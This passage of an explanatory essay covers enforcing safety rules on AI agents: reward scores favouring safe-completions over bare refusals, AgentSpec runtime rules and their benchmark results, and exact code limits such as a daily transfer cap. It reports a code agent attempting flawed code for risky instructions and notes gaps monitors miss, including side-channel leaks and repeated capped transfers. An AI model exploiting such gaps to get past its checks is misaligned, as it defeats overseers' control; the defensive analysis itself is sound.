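| Full operational details | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| General guidance with one borderline detail | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |
| General guidance only | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| A bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

The reward rules out serious violations and scores useful refusals higher than bare ones. But it is only a soft constraint on minor violations, since the response with borderline detail scores slightly higher here. A developer could use the same product as a DSPy metric and reject any output with s below 1, but the result would still depend on the judge that assigns s.

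Yuan and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in a controlled experiment, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT and four responses to each. Safe-completion improved safety on requests with unclear intent and left it about the same on clearly harmless or malicious ones. Among safe responses to malicious requests, average helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale.

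Part of that gain comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal one point, general safety information two, and concrete alternatives three, so a model that learns to add alternatives to its refusals gains two points by definition. A language model also assigned the grades. Still, the comparison is direct evidence that a program can become more useful without answering more of the dangerous part of a request. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a shorter account of the work, adds that GPT-5's unsafe responses were less severe than o3's.

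The policy behind the scores is hard to express as code. The test is now whether a response would meaningfully help someone cause harm, taking into account how specific and actionable it is. For example, the model may give a broad overview of how car thieves operate but not targeted instructions. The request still matters, because if a user states an intent to cause harm, the model should refuse even general information it could otherwise provide. OpenAI's October 2026 revision of its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, also leaves more to the model's judgment in cases the instructions don't cover, and a developer can't write an exact test for good judgment in those cases.

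Code can still support the parts that have a fixed form. The bank could add a referral to its type for declining:

```python
class Declined(pydantic.BaseModel):
    kind: Literal["declined"]
    referral: Literal["representative", "fraud_team", "branch"]
```

The program would show a fixed explanation for each value, so the daughter could learn what to do next. The model might choose the wrong referral, but that mistake is fairly harmless. A third type for partial answers would need a free text field, and checking that text would again require a judge.

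### Where harm is an action

Rules are more reliable when the harm comes from an action rather than a sentence. A money transfer has a sender, a recipient and an amount, and the program can check all three before the transfer goes through. A sentence describing a transfer is harder to check because it might be a warning, a joke or a lie, whereas the tool call has the same effect however it is interpreted.

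Wang and colleagues designed AgentSpec for such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. In AgentSpec's syntax, a rule for the bank could look like this:

```
rule @own_accounts_only
trigger ReadAccount
check !is_own_account
enforce stop
end
```

When the agent is about to read an account, AgentSpec runs the check, an ordinary Python function. If the account doesn't belong to the customer, AgentSpec stops the agent. A rule can also require the user's confirmation, run a predefined action, or report the violation to the model so that it can choose another action. In the version for LangChain, a framework for building agents, AgentSpec steps in after the model chooses an action and before the tool runs.

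For the code agent, Wang and colleagues wrote 25 rules and tested them on 750 risky instructions. The agent refused some instructions and tried to run code for 422. In 58 of those cases, the code didn't contain the requested flaw. The rules flagged 333 of the other 364, or 91%. Of the 31 misses, 22 were code that leaks information through side channels such as timing. When the researchers inspected the 333 flagged programs, they judged 58, about one in six, to be harmless and let them run.

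The rules stopped every hazardous robot task in ten categories. Without them, the robot completed up to 79% of the hazardous tasks in a category. With the rules, the share of safe tasks it completed fell slightly, from 58.62% to 54.26%. The car obeyed the law in all eight test scenarios. A check took less than three milliseconds on average, while the code agent took about 25 seconds per task.

These are good results, but the researchers wrote the rules by hand from the benchmark's own descriptions of the risks. The tests therefore show that people can express many known risks as rules and enforce those rules with little overhead. They provide less evidence about risks that the researchers hadn't read about.

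Some rules on actions can be exact even when they depend on a long history. One of the examples in *What Can Be Enforced?* is a daily limit on transfers to each recipient:

```python
def transfer(to, amount):
    key = (to, today())
    if amount <= 0 or spent[key] + amount > DAILY_LIMIT:
        raise PermissionError("Transfer not allowed.")
    spent[key] += amount
    send_money(to, amount)
```

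The date has to come from a trusted clock, not the model. The test for positive amounts is also needed, because a negative transfer would lower the total and allow a larger transfer later. If the function is the only way to send money, no prompt can get the agent past the limit. Ray contrasts this with a rule against emailing personal data to unapproved recipients. Code can check the recipient exactly, but deciding whether the email contains personal data requires a fallible judge.

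Ray also shows that the rule language affects what an auditor can verify. If rules can use two counters that go up and down, no algorithm can always determine whether a set of rules will ever block anything. An algorithm can always determine this in a more limited language, where counters only go up and each is compared with a fixed number. That language is enough for spending limits, quotas and rules against acting after a user has withdrawn permission.

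*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) notes that most defenses shipped with agents are rule-based. It says the rules are difficult to inspect, reuse or verify because developers rewrite them in ordinary code for each application. A shared rule language would help, but not if the rules rely on text that an attacker can change.

Most rules also cover only a short stretch of behavior. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* calls run-time rules the most practical approach available, but notes that they guarantee the safety of only one or a few steps, not the whole task. For example, an agent with a daily limit of £500 could send a fraudster £500 every day for a month without breaking the rule.
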